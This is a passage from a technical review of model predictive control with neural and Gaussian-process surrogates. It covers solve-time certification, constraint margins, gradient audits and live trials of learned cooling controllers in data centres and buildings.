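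The full solve also met the deadline easily, taking 1.9 ms on average and 4.6 ms at worst. The single Newton step took 1.1 ms on average, but simulating the policy beforehand took another 11.6 ms, mostly because the simulation ran in Python. Ghezzi and colleagues expect compiled code to be at least ten times faster. As tested, the single-step method was slower than the full solve and allowed small violations that the full solve avoided.

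### Why average times cannot certify a deadline

A controller must meet its deadline at every interval, and solve times can vary widely between intervals. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) timed a nonlinear MPC controller that swings up a pendulum, and *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) timed one for a simulated chemical reactor. Each paper also timed a neural network that imitates its controller.

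| Controller | Average | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, nonlinear MPC | 114 ms | 733 ms |
| Pendulum, network on a laptop processor | 4.8 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Reactor, robust nonlinear MPC | 20.7 ms | 85.8 ms |
| Reactor, network | 0.59 ms | 1.85 ms |

At its average solve time, the pendulum's solver could make almost nine decisions per second, but its slowest solve means it can reliably make only 1.4. The networks' slowest runs also took two to three times the average, even though networks have no iterations that could vary in number. This variation matters little for the chemical reactor, because its control interval is 30 seconds and even the slowest solve used only 0.3 per cent of it.

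Solve times also vary for convex problems. *Robust and Efficient Embedded Convex Optimization through First-Order Adaptive Caching* (2025) ran a convex solver on a microcontroller for 1,000 random problems. The average solve took 12.5 ms, but one in twenty took more than 29 ms.

The slowest solve in a test is a better guide than the average, but it does not guarantee that later solves will finish on time. If 16,000 independent solves all finish on time, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 5,300 will be late. That could still mean a late plan every 44 hours on average at one decision every 30 seconds, or every 53 seconds at 100 decisions per second. Solves in the same simulation run are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent solves.

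The average solve time mostly reflects steady running, when warm starts work well. They work badly after a sudden change in load, so the solver takes longest, and its plan may be late, just when the plant may be heading for a limit. A test that leaves out such changes will make the solver look faster than it is in those conditions.

A proof can replace the test if the number of iterations has a known maximum. Wu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, write that most MPC solvers have to trade a certified worst case against average speed. Their algorithm has a certificate and runs five times as fast as their earlier certified one. It solves only convex quadratic problems in which every variable has a fixed lower and upper bound and there are no other constraints. For $n$ variables and a tolerance $\epsilon$, it needs at most

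$$\left\lceil\frac{\log(2n/\epsilon)}{-2\log\!\left(1-0.2348/\sqrt{2n}\right)}\right\rceil$$

iterations. A plan with ten steps, two actions and four states has 60 variables, so with a tolerance of one millionth the maximum is 430 iterations, whatever the measured state.

*Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2026) applies this to nonlinear plants. A Koopman model makes the predictions linear, but the algorithm still can't handle the equations that link states to actions as constraints. Wu and colleagues therefore move them into the objective, which penalises differences between the planned states and the model's predictions. Suppose the limit is 24 °C and the model predicts 24.5 °C for a certain action. The solver can still choose that action by entering 24 °C in the plan and accepting the penalty for the half-degree difference. Wu and colleagues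 describe this as another way of softening the state limits. The controller is guaranteed a solution within 430 iterations, but that solution may break the limit even according to the model.

The certificate also gives a number of iterations, not a time in seconds. Wu and colleagues convert iterations to seconds by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the processor's average speed, but a processor that is busy with other work can run slower than its average. On the camera mount, the solver never took more than 2.8 ms, but the whole loop once took 44 ms.

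## Closed-loop simulations: when the plan is within limits and the plant is not

Even when the solver finds a feasible plan in time, the plant can exceed its limit because the model is wrong. Engineers can study this failure separately from missed deadlines by making a simulated plant wait for the solver. Halilovic and Zhang did this with their laser controller. Their solver converged at every step of every closed-loop run, yet in one run the steel exceeded its temperature limit by 51 K.

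### A laser that turns back into its own heat

Laser powder bed fusion builds metal parts by melting powder along a track with a laser. Heat accumulates where the laser returns to material it has just heated, especially at sharp corners, and too much heat causes defects. Halilovic and Zhang simplify this to a laser that heats a solid block of stainless steel along a fixed path. The controller sets the laser's power every 0.125 milliseconds and must keep the hottest point on the surface between 760 and 800 K, far below the melting point of steel. The upper limit is hard because exceeding it could damage the material, but the lower limit is soft because the block starts cold and needs time to heat up.

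A detailed physics simulation serves as the plant. It solves the heat equation at about 320,000 points in the block and supplies the temperatures that a thermal camera would measure. Each step takes about a tenth of a second to compute, so the controller plans with a neural network instead. The network receives the planned power for the next five steps, the laser's positions and velocities, the current peak temperature, and the current temperature at the five places the laser will reach next. It predicts the peak temperature for all five steps at once.

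Halilovic and Zhang first trained this network on 320 simulated scans along horizontal lines, vertical lines and spirals. The controller using it kept new vertical and spiral scans below 800 K. They then tried a diagonal path with a sharp reversal, which the training data did not include. When the laser turned back into its own hot trail, the network under-predicted the peak temperature by up to 91 K. The true temperature reached 851 K and stayed above the limit for 22 steps, or 2.75 milliseconds.

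If the largest error and the highest temperature occurred at the same step, the network was predicting 760 K for that step, the bottom of the permitted range. That prediction would not have led the solver to reduce the power, even with a much stricter upper limit.

### Corners in the training data, and a margin on the limit

To fix the problem at the corner, Halilovic and Zhang trained a second network on the same number of scans, but made 40 per cent of them random zigzags with turns of up to 170 degrees. They kept the diagonal test path out of the training data. They later also lowered the solver's limit on predicted temperature from 800 K to 787 K. The highest true temperatures, in kelvin, were as follows.

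| Training paths and limit given to the solver | Vertical | Spiral | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth paths, 800 K | 795.4 | 798.3 | 851.1 |
| Smooth paths and zigzags, 800 K | 805.8 | 802.7 | 801.4 |
| Smooth paths and zigzags, 787 K | 796.3 | 799.5 | 791.8 |

The zigzags reduced the excess on the diagonal path from 51.1 K to 1.4 K, and only one step exceeded the limit. But the second network had fewer training examples of smooth paths, and its typical error on them roughly doubled. The controller now broke the limit on paths where it had previously stayed within it, by 5.8 K in one step on the vertical path and by up to 2.7 K in five steps on the spiral. On the diagonal path, the second network tended to over-predict, which made the controller less likely to exceed the upper limit but more likely to fall below the lower one. The share of steps below 760 K rose from 19 to 36 per cent.

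The 13 K margin removed the remaining violations on all three paths with little loss of performance. Average laser power changed by less than 0.5 per cent, and the steel was below 760 K for almost the same share of the time as before. On the diagonal path the controller had to adjust the power more sharply, by an average of 0.79 watts per step instead of 0.58.

Each entry in the table comes from one run without sensor noise, and retraining the network can change the result by several kelvin. In a separate comparison, Halilovic and Zhang retrained it on the same mix of paths without the margin. The excess fell from 5.8 K to 2.7 K on the vertical path and from 1.4 K to zero on the diagonal. The drop from 51 K is far too large to be due to variation between training runs, but the smaller differences could be.

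### How Halilovic and Zhang chose 13 K

They calculated the margin from 25,280 short stretches of simulation that they had held back from training. For each one, they measured how far the true temperature one step ahead exceeded the network's prediction:

$$r=\max\left(0,\ T_{\text{true}}-T_{\text{predicted}}\right).$$

Over-predictions count as zero because they cannot cause a violation of the upper limit. In 95 per cent of cases $r$ was at most 13.2 K, which Halilovic and Zhang rounded down to 13 K. A margin based on errors in both directions would have been 18.5 K, nearly half of the 40 K range.

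By construction, the under-prediction exceeded the margin in about 5 per cent of the held-back cases, or some 1,260 of them. A scan of 320 steps with the same pattern of errors would contain about 16 such errors. An error this large causes a violation only if the planned temperature is close enough to 787 K at that moment, and this never happened in the three test runs. It nearly happened on the spiral, where the true temperature rose 12.5 K above the limit given to the solver and stopped 0.5 K below the real limit.

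The margin may also be too small for new scans. Each held-back case covers five steps, and the next case in the same simulation starts one step later. Halilovic and Zhang split these overlapping cases at random, so most held-back cases have near-copies in the training data, and the network's errors on them are probably smaller than on a new scan. They avoided this problem in their accuracy tests by using newly simulated scans. They say the margin has no formal guarantee and is not designed to cover the larger errors that an unfamiliar shape can cause.

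### A solver 330 times too slow

The controller was too slow to run a real laser. On a 14-core processor, one solve took 41 milliseconds on average and 71.7 at worst, while the control interval is 0.125 milliseconds. The average solve therefore lasts about 330 intervals, which is longer than an entire 40-millisecond test scan.

Halilovic and Zhang describe the controller as a tool for design and validation, not for real-time use. To speed it up, they suggest applying several steps of each plan before solving again, but even all five steps of a plan cover only 0.625 milliseconds, which leaves the solver about 66 times too slow. They also suggest training a network to replace the solver, but a single evaluation of the present surrogate takes 0.42 milliseconds, which is more than three intervals.

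An engineer could still use the controller to work out a power schedule for a known path in advance. But when the machine ran that schedule, no new measurements would correct the model's errors.

### Why the open-loop tests missed the problem

Before running the controller, Halilovic and Zhang tested both networks on scans with random laser power. The first network had a lower root-mean-square error than the second on the diagonal path (13.0 K against 14.2 K), the vertical path (3.7 K against 5.9 K) and the spiral (4.9 K against 8.8 K). An engineer choosing by these errors would have picked the first network, but the steel overheated by 51 K when the controller used it.

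An average error can hide a rare but large one. Suppose one surrogate is wrong by 3 K on 99 steps out of 100 and by 90 K on the other, while a second is wrong by 9.5 K on every step. Both have a root-mean-square error of about 9.5 K. A 13 K margin covers the 9.5 K errors but falls 77 K short of the 90 K error. The largest error in the open-loop tests, 80 K for the first network and 71 K for the second, was little better as a guide, because it does not show whether the prediction was too high or too low, or whether the steel was near its limit.

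Random tests also cover different states from those that occur under control. In the open-loop scans, the power jumped between random levels, so the temperature seldom stayed between 760 and 800 K for long and was rarely in that range just as the laser reversed. The controller keeps the steel in that range for the whole scan, so the surface is already hot when the laser reaches each corner.

A controller that minimises cost tends to operate at its limits. The laser controller's cost function penalises power, which pushes the temperature towards the lower limit, and the temperature reaches the upper limit only at its peaks. In a cooling plant, the lowest-cost plan keeps the temperature at the upper limit, so small violations might be more common there than in the laser study for model errors of the same relative size.

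Better open-loop accuracy did not improve control in other comparisons either. When Halilovic and Zhang varied the horizon from three to ten steps, the open-loop error on the diagonal path fell from 20.2 to 9.8 K, but the closed-loop excess showed no such trend. It was 3.6, 0, 7.1 and 0 K for horizons of three, five, seven and ten steps.

A closed-loop test can also mislead if it counts violations of only one limit. Halilovic and Zhang also built a network that predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next. With this network, the steel never exceeded 800 K, although the network's errors were two to three times those of the five-step network. On the diagonal path, the network over-predicted the temperature by 19 K on average, so the controller used too little power and the steel was below 760 K for 64 per cent of the time.

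Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees*, call the general problem objective mismatch, meaning that the model that predicts best does not necessarily give the best control. They therefore train their network on the results of control as well as on prediction error.

### Checking the gradient as well as the prediction

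A solver uses the surrogate's slopes as well as its predictions, and the slopes can be wrong even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose that a room's temperature falls by 10 °C per unit of fan speed $u$, and that a surrogate predicts it correctly apart from a small ripple of $0.1\sin(200u)$. The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1 °C, but the ripple's slope varies between −20 and +20, so the surrogate's slope varies between −30 and +10. At some speeds the surrogate's slope is positive, which wrongly implies that a faster fan would warm the room.

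Halilovic and Zhang compared their network's slopes with those from the physics simulation at points along the spiral path. The sign was right every time, but the size was off by an average of 2.8 K per watt, compared with a typical slope of about 7 K per watt. They argue that this is good enough because IPOPT adjusts the length of its steps. However, IPOPT checks each step against the same network, so its checks cannot reveal errors in the network's slopes. If the network's slope is 7 K per watt and the true slope is 4.2, a reduction in power meant to lower the temperature by 10 K lowers it by only 6 K.

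Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, turn this kind of comparison into a formal test, which they call an action-gradient audit. They start a detailed flow simulation twice from the same state $x$, once with the action $a$ slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered, and measure the difference in the control objective $J$:

$$g=\frac{J(x,a+\epsilon)-J(x,a-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon}.$$

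They repeat this for each action at states outside the surrogate's training data, and compare the results with the surrogate's own derivatives. To pass, the two sets of gradients must have a correlation of at least 0.70 and the same sign in at least 70 per cent of cases. When there are several actuators, the median of their correlations must also be at least 0.50. Kong and Fresca fixed these thresholds before the comparisons, but no theory links them to how well a controller will perform.

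The audit covered four simulated problems. In two, rotating cylinders alter the flow around themselves to reduce drag and sideways forces. In the third, four adjustable forces calm a turbulent flow. The fourth is a chaotic equation with eight actuators, run with a strong and a weak background force.

| Surrogate | Gradient correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One cylinder | 0.996 | pass |
| Three cylinders, from forces only | 0.459 | fail |
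| Three cylinders, from the whole flow field | 0.938 | pass |
| Turbulent flow | 0.53 | fail |
| Chaotic equation, strong force, at reference actions | 0.979 | pass |
| Chaotic equation, weak force, at the actions used | −0.02 to 0.05 | fail |

The three-cylinder surrogate that receives only the forces on the cylinders and their current rotation predicted the objective with a correlation of 0.9996, but its gradients had a correlation of only 0.459 with the true ones. The objective is easy to predict because it is calculated from those forces. The flow's response to a change in rotation is harder to predict because it depends on the wake behind the cylinders, which the forces do not fully describe. Kong and Fresca fitted a simple feedback rule to this surrogate's gradients, and it made the objective 18 per cent worse than no control. The same kind of rule, fitted to the gradients of the surrogate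 that receives the whole flow field, improved the objective by 16 per cent.

A surrogate that passed the audit could still produce a poor controller. The one-cylinder surrogate had nearly perfect gradients at the eight states tested, but when Kong and Fresca used it to train a neural network controller from a random start, the objective ended up 0.52 per cent worse than with no control. Training had moved the controller towards a way of rotating the cylinder that the measured gradients did not support. When Kong and Fresca instead started from a rule based on the audited gradients and at first penalised departures from it, the controller improved the objective by 3.3 per cent.

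A surrogate can also pass the audit at one set of actions and fail it at another. For the chaotic equation with the weak force, a surrogate passed at the reference actions. Kong and Fresca then used it to build two controllers, which pushed the actuators closer to their maximum. They repeated the audit around the controllers' chosen actions, and the correlation fell to about zero. Both controllers performed very badly.

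A surrogate that fails the audit can still have useful gradients. The turbulence surrogate failed all three criteria because its gradient did not vary from state to state as the true gradient does. Yet at all 20 states tested, a small enough step in the direction given by its gradient would have improved the objective.

### What the audit means for MPC

Kong and Fresca train policies instead of running MPC, so no solver computes a plan while their controllers operate. Their control problems limit the actions but not the state of the flow. Their results therefore cannot show how often an MPC controller would break a temperature limit.

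The reason for checking gradients still applies. Policy training follows the surrogate's gradient before the controller goes into use, and an MPC solver follows it again at every interval. New measurements correct the starting state of each plan, but not the surrogate's estimate of what an action will do. An MPC solver also uses the gradients of the limits, so an audit for a cooling plant should test how the predicted temperature responds to each action, both near the limit and at the actions the controller actually chooses. Finding those actions requires a closed-loop run first.

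Such an audit would also need to check the size of the gradients. Kong and Fresca deliberately ignore size, because a gradient that is too large or too small by a constant factor still points in the right direction and correlates perfectly with the true gradient. But size matters for a temperature limit. If a surrogate predicts that extra water flow cools twice as well as it does, the controller will request only half the extra flow needed.

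The audit needs a simulator that can restart from exactly the same state, which a real plant cannot do. The audit can also be slow. In the Singapore server hall described earlier, one CFD simulation takes about five minutes. Testing ten cooling settings at 20 states would require 400 simulations, or about 33 hours.

### Margins with a stated probability

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a margin with a stated probability of being large enough. An engineer collects $m$ errors from cases the network was not trained on, sorts them, and uses the error at position

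$$\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the margin, counting from the smallest. With 99 errors and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it takes one of the top five, so the probability is 5 per cent. This works for any network and any distribution of errors.

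For the laser, the formula selects the 24,017th smallest of the 25,280 errors, which is practically the 95th percentile that Halilovic and Zhang used. The formal version adds the assumption of exchangeability, meaning that the old errors and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. A controller can easily violate this assumption, because the old errors may come from random actions or an earlier controller, while the new controller chooses its own actions and so changes which errors occur. Tightening the limit changes its actions again.

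Xu and colleagues use conformal margins to control the heating of a simulated apartment building in Spain during a very cold week. A transformer predicts the temperatures of eight zones, and EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, serves as the plant. They calculate a separate margin for each step of the horizon because prediction errors usually grow further ahead. Two of their controllers are policies trained through the transformer, and a third solves an MPC problem online. In a stress test, tightening the temperature limits by these margins removed all violations for the policies and 99.4 per cent of them for MPC.

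The probability that Xu and colleagues can certify is much lower than these results suggest. It applies to the policies and covers only the next 15-minute step. It equals the share of test cases in which the tightened limits held, minus an allowance for the finite number of tests, minus $\alpha$. With 200 tests, all successful, 95 per cent confidence and $\alpha=0.05$, it would be $1-0.087-0.05$, or about 86 per cent. Across the settings they tried, the median for their new policy was 81.4 per cent, which would still allow about 18 violations in the 96 steps of a day. For a conventionally trained policy the median was zero, so the method could certify nothing.

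Margins can also become too large to use. If a room must stay between 20 and 24 °C, a margin of more than 2 °C on each side leaves no permitted temperature. Xu and colleagues found that longer horizons made this more likely, and that training the network to predict several steps ahead helped.

They also explain why they avoid the worst-case sum described earlier, with its growth factor $L$. Their network takes a history of past readings as input, and most of these move unchanged into the next step's history, so $L$ cannot be less than 1 with the usual way of measuring distance. In the earlier example, that makes the margin at least 2.4 °C after 12 steps, which is too large for a room that must stay between 20 and 24 °C.

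### When the plant leaves familiar territory

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) let the margin depend on the planned state and action, rather than using a single margin for each step however familiar the state is. They give calibration errors from nearby states more weight than errors from distant ones, and use a second neural network to estimate how the error varies between states. The controller can then keep further from obstacles where the model is unreliable, or choose a route through more familiar states.

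In one test, a simulated quadcopter had to fly around a spherical obstacle. Close to the obstacle, it experienced an extra downward pull that was missing from the training data. MPC with margins succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four of ten for MPC without margins. One of the two failures with margins was a numerical problem that did not lead to a collision. With ten runs each, chance could explain a difference of this size. The margins also increased the average computing time from 63 to 222 milliseconds per step.

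The guarantee assumes that the model's error changes gradually from one state to the next. The extra pull near the obstacle begins abruptly at a boundary, so it may not fit this assumption well. The guarantee also weakens with each new plan. Srinivasan and colleagues allow a 10 per cent risk over 15 steps, or 0.67 per cent per step, and add the risk of one step for every new plan. After 150 plans the total reaches 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk, even without the further deductions for unfamiliar states. Their working version also leaves out the error from linearising the network, which they report is small in practice.

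Adding up risks step by step can make margins larger than necessary. If 12 steps share a total risk of 5 per cent equally, each is allowed only about 0.4 per cent and so needs a large margin. But a single gust of wind can cause errors at all 12 steps, and adding up the risks counts it 12 times. Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, instead treats the errors over a whole horizon as one case, which either stays inside the margins or does not. In numerical experiments, this required smaller margins than adding up separate risks.

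Calafiore proves this only for linear systems, where the error does not depend on the plant's operating point. An engineer can therefore replay recorded disturbances and get the same errors that will occur under the controller. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) also relies on this independence. A neural network's error usually does depend on the state and the action, as it did at the laser's corner, and Calafiore leaves a full theory for nonlinear systems open. Even for linear systems, the guarantee covers only a limited period. A permanent guarantee would need a separate backup controller that is robust to every permitted disturbance.

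### Gaussian processes and reachable sets

A Gaussian process is a learned model that returns a standard deviation with each prediction, small near the training data and larger further away. Under suitable assumptions, the true value stays within $\beta$ standard deviations of the prediction at all states at once, with a chosen probability. An engineer can therefore use $\beta$ standard deviations as a margin, even at states that the optimiser picks because the prediction there is too favourable.

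*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bound to surround each plan with a tube, a set of states that must contain the real plant's state. The paper proves that, with a single overall probability, the optimisation remains solvable at every step (recursive feasibility) and the plant stays within all limits for unlimited time. The proof requires a known bound on how irregular the unknown part of the plant can be, a known bound on disturbances, and a feedback rule that pulls neighbouring trajectories together, which keeps the tube from growing without limit. In a simulation of a quadcopter flying close to a hill, the new tube stayed bounded, while an older method's tube became so large that the calculation broke down after about one second of a 7.5-second horizon.

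The example does not meet all the conditions of the proof. Dubied and colleagues followed other researchers in using a fixed $\beta$, here 3.0, instead of calculating it. They took the bound on the unknown function's slope from the true function, which an operator would not know. They also softened the limits so that the solver's intermediate problems would always have a solution. The simulation allowed the solver up to 50 iterations per 150-millisecond control interval. Each iteration took 51 milliseconds, or 89 when the controller also learned during flight, so a real quadcopter would have had time for only one or two.

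Much of that time is spent evaluating the Gaussian process, which becomes slower as the data grow. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a model that has a fixed number of terms, and aims to keep an error bound that holds everywhere. Like the work of Dubied and colleagues, it assumes that engineers already have a physical model and need to learn only what that model leaves out.

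Software can calculate a set that contains every state a neural network could predict under disturbances of a given size. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) trains networks so that these sets stay small, then plans with the whole set instead of a single prediction. Under larger disturbances, this method succeeded more often than ordinary MPC with an ordinary network, especially for a quadcopter. But the sets are calculated from the network, so they contain the real plant's states only if the assumed disturbances are large enough to cover the network's errors.

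When data are scarce, a margin wide enough to cover the model's uncertainty can leave the controller with almost no permitted actions. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) addressed this problem in industrial batch processes, where the controller has to learn from few observations. Limits that had to hold with a set probability could become too restrictive, so the researchers softened some of them with a penalty. This still strongly discouraged violations, but those limits no longer held with the chosen probability.

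## Field use: cooling plants in data centres and buildings

Operators have let learned controllers run working cooling plants in the trials described below. Google used a linear model to plan cooling on one of its server floors. In two buildings, Google and the building-controls company Trane used neural networks to predict violations, but compared sampled actions instead of following gradients. A data centre in China ran a neural network policy whose training penalised high temperatures. None of these trials used the full combination that Cao and colleagues proposed, in which a solver follows the gradients of a neural surrogate under explicit limits.

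### A linear model on Google's server floor

The earliest of these trials with a full technical paper is from Google. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a large server floor with many dozens of air handling units, which blow air over coils of chilled water. Every 30 seconds the controller set each unit's fan speed and water valve to hold the air entering the servers near a target temperature and keep a small pressure difference between the cold and hot aisles. Previously, each unit had its own PID controller, a simple feedback rule that reacts to the gap between a measurement and its target.

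The model predicts the next temperatures and pressures $x_t$ from the last five measurements and actions:

$$x_t=\sum_{k=1}^{5}A_k x_{t-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}B_k u_{t-k}+C\,d_{t-1}$$

Here $u$ contains the fan speeds and valve positions, and $d$ contains things the controller cannot change, such as server power and the temperature of the incoming water. The planning problem has about 1,200 variables and is convex, because the model and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic. Lazic and colleagues also built the floor's layout into the model. Each sensor's reading depends only on nearby units, and units in similar positions share the same coefficients, so three hours of data were enough to fit the model.

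The only hard limits are a range for each command and a maximum change in it per step. The objective penalises the squared difference between the temperature and its target, so air that is too cold is penalised as much as air that is too warm by the same amount. An operator who wants to stay below a maximum temperature has to set the target some way below it.

Lazic and colleagues solved the problem with Adam, a gradient method better known for training neural networks. They wrote each command as the previous command plus the maximum change times $\tanh(z)$, and cut the result off at the ends of the permitted range. Since $\tanh(z)$ lies between −1 and 1, every value of $z$ gives a permitted command, and the solver can stop at any moment without breaking an action limit. However, the problem is no longer convex in $z$, and the gradient is zero where the cut-off applies, which can leave the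 solver stuck. Lazic and colleagues report that the solver converged well within the 30 seconds.

The paper compares one day of MPC with a week of the old PID control, using the same targets. MPC lowered the quadratic cost by 18 per cent, but the actual cost of power and water by only 6 per cent. A second version, which controlled the air temperature at the servers instead of the temperature of the air leaving each unit, lowered that actual cost by 9 per cent. These comparisons exclude times when a temperature or pressure was off target, about a quarter of the data in the test against PID. This makes the costs comparable, but removes the periods that matter most for enforcing limits. The paper doesn't report the number of violations or describe a fallback controller.

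Lazic and colleagues also trained a model on a week of the PID controllers' records, 56 times as much data as the three-hour set. MPC strayed further from its targets with this model than with the three-hour one, and cost 7 per cent more even when on target. The PID controllers had kept the outgoing air temperature at a fixed offset from the incoming water temperature, so a model could predict the air temperature well from that offset without learning what the valve does. Lazic and colleagues had instead collected the three-hour set by varying every fan and valve at random within a safe range. They thought a neural network might improve control, but expected it to need more than a few hours of such data and to be harder to plan with.

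### Google's plant controller and its safeguards

A different Google system controlled the cooling of several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that neural networks predicted every five minutes how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints.

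The company's post describes eight safeguards. The system discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence, and checked the rest against a list of limits from the operators. The control system at the data centre checked each command again when it arrived from the cloud. If the plant still broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, gradually, to avoid sudden changes. Operators could switch to the older rules at any time. Google also gave up some savings by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used.

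Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. They do not say how often the plants broke a limit or how often the fallback took over.

### Two buildings with Trane

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in much more detail. The system controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, it worked as follows.

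1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits on actions.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited measurements would reach.
3. It discarded every combination that failed the test $\mu+\sigma\le u_{\max}$ for an upper limit $u_{\max}$, where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation.
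4. It usually applied the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5 per cent of steps it tried a promising but uncertain one, to collect new data.

The third step is a form of constraint tightening that uses a wider margin where the networks disagree. There is no stated probability that the margin is large enough, because ten networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same direction.

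Luo and colleagues describe the controller in the two buildings as reinforcement learning, and say that its core algorithm resembles the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the label for the two buildings, but not for Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that the controller there was not predictive control. The label matters little for enforcing limits, because the controller in the two buildings used neural networks to predict the results of possible actions and rejected those that would break a limit, much as model predictive control does.

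Sampling avoids the problem in the fan example, where a local solver stopped at a speed of 0.25 although faster speeds were feasible. It was practical here because the controller chose only one action at a time. With 100,000 candidates per step, a two-step plan would have ten billion combinations. Luo and colleagues also had to use a set of rules, rather than the search, to choose the number of chillers. A chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours, so that choice required a two-hour prediction.

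Each trial lasted three months, with the new and existing controllers running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling load, and found savings of 13 per cent in the mixed-use complex and 9 per cent on the campus. They write in their introduction that the new controller satisfied the system's constraints, but at the site for which they show data, it met the limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. Some limits were too tight, and both controllers broke them until the engineers corrected the limits.

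The existing rules, called the sequence of operations, took over when a violation exceeded a set tolerance or when no candidate action passed the tests. Trane's staff then had to re-enable the new controller by hand. Luo and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but they found that conflicting limits sometimes left no candidates. In other cases the existing rules took actions that the new controller's limits forbade, and the engineers relaxed those limits. The facility managers could easily recognise a violation, but had never needed to write down a complete and consistent list of limits.

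The trial also had the problem that Lazic and colleagues had found in the PID records. Early networks predicted well, but their predictions did not depend on the actions, because the old rules had rarely varied those actions. To detect this, the engineers changed one setting in the model, such as a chiller's temperature by 0.5 °F, and compared the predicted effect with the one they expected from experience and past data. These tests resemble Kong and Fresca's action-gradient audit, but use engineering knowledge instead of a simulator that can restart from the same state. The engineers used the average result of dozens of tests as their main criterion for deploying a new model, and sometimes accepted a larger prediction error to improve that average. They also discarded the old controller's data, although there was about ten times as much of it.

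### A policy in a commercial data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a policy that set the fan speeds and water valves of air-cooling units every five minutes in two server rooms of a large data centre in China. They trained it on 15 to 20 months of records, without trial and error in the plant. Training used a neural network model of the room's thermal behaviour, but at run time the controller only evaluated the policy, so there was no solver that could miss a deadline.

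The air entering the servers had to stay below 25 °C. This limit appears only in the training reward, which subtracts a penalty proportional to

$$\ln\left(1+e^{T-25}\right)$$

for each temperature sensor. The expression is 0.007 at 20 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 5.007 at 30 °C. It is a soft constraint that starts to discourage high temperatures slightly before they reach the limit. Nothing in the policy itself prevents an action that would lead to a violation.

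Zhan and colleagues ran the policy for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 and observed no violations. The operator first let it control four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven, so for much of that time it controlled only some of the units. In the longest reported run, 14 days, it controlled four of ten units while PID controllers ran the rest and could compensate for its mistakes. The reported runs in which it controlled every unit lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 hours in the other.

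The policy kept the air well below 25 °C, so the trial gives little evidence of how the policy behaves near the limit. Even if the 2,000 hours were independent and alike, a run without violations would give 95 per cent confidence only that violations occur less than once every 28 days on average.

The savings of 14 to 21 per cent are reductions in the air-cooling units' electricity use relative to that of the servers, and exclude the chillers and water pumps. In the first room, the units drew about 25 kilowatts under PID control, while the servers drew about 550. The 21 per cent figure comes from comparing the 24-hour run in November with two daytime periods of PID control in May. Zhan and colleagues also recorded both rooms just before and after the policy took over all units in the autumn. The units' relative electricity use fell clearly, while the incoming water temperature and the pump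 speed hardly changed.

The policy's commands went directly to the cooling units, and the description of the deployed software includes no automatic fallback. Each command was the average of the policy's latest five outputs, to smooth the control. If the policy suddenly called for full cooling, the units would receive a fifth of the change at once and the full change after 20 minutes.

| Live trial | Interval | Reported operation | Violations | Automatic fallback |
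|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | 30 s | about a day per version | not reported | none described |
| Gamble and Gao | 5 min | nine months | not reported | yes |
| Luo and colleagues | 5 min | three months per site, alternate days | some, at a rate similar to the old rules | yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | 5 min | over 2,000 hours | none observed | none described |

### Testing each action in a digital twin first

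*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that places a digital twin between the policies and the plant. The twin is a simulation that software keeps adjusting to match the plant's latest measurements. Several DRL policies each propose an action, and the twin predicts each action's result from the plant's current state. If a predicted result breaks a limit, the software replaces the action with the nearest one it classifies as safe. It then selects the best candidate, which an engineer can approve, change or replace with a cautious alternative.

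This check can catch a policy that trained poorly, ignores one of the limits, or responds badly to an unusual state that the twin predicts correctly. It can't catch an error in the twin. Zhang and colleagues train the policies in the same twin that later checks them, so a policy may learn to exploit an error that the check then repeats. A failed valve or a sudden rise in server load after the check would also go unnoticed until the next measurement.

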